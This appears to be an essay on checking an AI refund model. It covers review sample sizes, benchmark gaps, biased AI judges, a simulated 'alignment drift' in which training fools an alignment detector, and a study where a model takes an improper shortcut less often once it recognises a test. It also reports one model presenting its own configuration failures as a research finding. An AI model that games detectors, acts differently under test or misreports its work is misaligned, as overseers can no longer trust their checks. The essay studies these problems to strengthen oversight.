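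If a review finds no breaches, dividing three by the number of cases reviewed gives a rough upper limit on the breach rate. To show that breaches occur in fewer than one decision in 10,000, the operator would need to review about 30,000 cases and find none. At three minutes each, the review would take 1,500 hours, most of a working year.

She also has to recognise a breach when she sees one. If she notices only half of them, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 2% after 300 apparently clean cases.

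The handler can learn more from a limited number of reviews by choosing cases where breaches are most likely. Suppose the shop suspects that breaches happen almost entirely when a customer has no receipt, which is 2% of requests. If the handler reviews 300 of those requests and finds no breaches, the rate among them is probably below 1%, or at most about 20 breaches in 100,000 decisions of all kinds. But this works only for faults someone has already thought of, so the shop also needs to review a random sample.

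The handler's practice work could supply one, because the model can record what it would have done with each request in her random tenth without acting on it. At 100 requests a day, that gives about 25,000 comparisons in a working year. If none of them showed a breach, the limit would be roughly 12 in 100,000. A shop that retrains the model every three months would have only about 6,000 comparisons for each version, which would raise the limit to about 50 in 100,000. This check covers only the first decision on a request, so it would miss mistakes that build up over several letters.

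Slow changes in ordinary agreement are also hard to see. If the model agrees with the handler on about 90% of a fresh sample of 300 each quarter, the difference between two quarters has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. A three-point loss each quarter would look like chance, but it would add up to twelve points after a year. The shop should therefore compare each new result with the first one as well as the previous one.

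### Equal on the benchmark, far apart at work

An option that takes less work is to trust the underlying model's scores on general benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared such scores with its own standards for staff. It gives models tasks that its employees regularly do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and people grade the results against a list of what they would require from an employee.

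*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which covered six models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

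A model that scores 65% can't necessarily be trusted with 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models also averaged 65% in the October round, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The models may also earn their points on the easier requirements. A refund letter, for example, could be polite, clear and correctly dated but promise the money to the wrong customer. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

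The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgement. Epoch had already dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt and staff had begun using the model for that work.

These tasks come from one organisation, and another employer might rank the two models the other way round, so the shop has good reason to run its own test. If it replaces the underlying model with another that has the same benchmark score, the new one may not meet the handler's standard equally well.

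### Can another model do the judging?

A second language model could read all 100,000 decisions and compare them with the shop's written standard. But Hong also reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce this bias and could make it worse. So a shop can't expect to remove the bias by using a more capable model.

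The size of this bias varies. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters grade stories. The models favoured their own character or model family only slightly, but a judge's character did change the scores it gave to identical stories. A generally forgiving judge might approve of a refund model that pays everyone, no matter who built the refund model.

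Using a judge from a different company may reduce favouritism, but two models can still make the same mistake. If both misread a certain bank's statements, the judge will approve the refusals the handler most needs to see. Before relying on a judge, the shop should compare its verdicts with hers on a few hundred cases, assessing the agreement with kappa and her own consistency, as it would for the refund model.

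It is safer to use a judge to choose which cases she reviews. Suppose 1% of 100,000 decisions are breaches, and the judge flags 90% of those along with 5% of the sound decisions. It flags 900 breaches and 4,950 sound decisions. She would have to read 5,850 files to find the 900 breaches, but the same number of randomly chosen files would contain only about 58. The judge would still miss 100 breaches, and if they are all of one kind, she might never find out unless she also reads some files that the judge didn't flag.

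### Could the checks select for hidden faults?

Each time the shop retrains the model, it fixes the faults its checks find and leaves the rest. Suppose each round of training adds ten faults and the checks find nine. After twelve rounds, the model has twelve faults left, unless later training happened to remove some. The checks can't find any of them, so the model passes every check.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal discussed a much more serious version of this in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (November 2025). Their "Alignment Drift Hypothesis" is that an AI system that starts out with the intended aims will generally lose them after enough modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for good behaviour with the same imperfect checks. They worry about systems that hide harmful goals, and they used two simple simulations to explore how this might happen.

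The first follows 10,000 agents that all start out aligned, meaning they have the intended aims. Each agent has a fixed probability of drifting into misalignment at each step, and its misalignment is either always or never detectable. After each step, the developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with aligned ones, whose drift probability and detectability are drawn from the values still present in the population.

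Undetectable misaligned agents are never removed, so their share keeps growing. But the growth slows, because the developers remove most of the agents that drift quickly. After 20 steps, most of the remaining agents take longer than 20 steps to drift. The population therefore loses about as much alignment between steps 20 and 40 as between steps 10 and 20. If few of the original agents are very stable, much more misalignment builds up before the growth slows.

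This slowing depends on having many agents to choose from and replacing the bad ones with aligned ones. A shop that patches its single refund model instead of replacing it gets little of that benefit.

The second simulation represents ordinary training. The model has four parameters: its capability, its alignment, and the bias and variability of the detector that measures its alignment. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

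loss = −(capability + detector reading − occasional penalty × alignment)

detector reading = the smaller of 1 and (alignment + detector bias) × random noise

The occasional penalty stands for small, accidental pushes away from the intended aims. The crucial assumption is that training can change the detector's bias as well as the model's alignment. This could happen with a lie detector that reads a network's internal activity, since training changes that activity.

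If alignment is 0.8 and the bias is 0.1, the detector reads 0.9 on average. Whenever it reads below 1, training can improve the reading by raising either number, so it raises both. Each correction makes the detector a little less accurate, so alignment can fall further before the next correction. Random noise has a similar effect even without any push towards misalignment, because training also raises the bias in response to false alarms. When the researchers added a penalty for distorting the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. They suggest that real networks may have such a penalty, if fooling the detector damages something the model needs for its work.

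Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false or won't matter in practice. Hiding a harmful goal is a very specific way to behave, so there is no obvious reason random changes would lead to it. The argument depends on two untested claims: that models hiding harmful goals far outnumber aligned models that perform equally well, and that training can move a model gradually from one kind to the other.

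The evidence they cite is mixed. Training against a lie detector has made the detector less effective, and fine-tuning on harmless data can remove safety training. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developer didn't train to be honest or harmless, seemed mostly benign in its written reasoning. In their own small test, Llama-3-70B hardly became more willing to break the law after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. GPT-4o mini became more willing and then less so, and they couldn't explain the difference. They leave open whether more capable systems would behave differently.

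The shop's twelve faults can go undetected just because the shop keeps using the same checks. This doesn't depend on the disputed assumptions that the model is hiding something or has a goal of its own. New kinds of check would find some of the twelve, as would an occasional review by someone who hasn't seen the usual list of faults.

The second simulation also suggests keeping some checks out of training. If the shop uses a judge's scores as a reward, the scores become less informative as the refund model learns to exploit the judge. A separate sample that only the handler reads avoids this. The protection weakens if the shop keeps training new versions until one passes her review, because that selects for flaws she overlooks.

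### When the model recognises a test

All these checks assume that the model behaves the same way when it is being tested as when it is not. The more easily it can recognise a test, the less the result shows about its ordinary work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative.

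For routine refunds, the shop can mostly avoid the problem by reviewing decisions the model has already made for real customers. The fixed set of old files needs more care, because requests for discontinued kettles with dates from two years ago might look like a test. The shop could update the dates and products and mix the files with the day's queue.

Rare temptations are harder to check this way. The log may contain no case in which deleting an account would have ended a serious complaint, so the shop would have to invent one. The model is also most likely to recognise a test when the case is invented.
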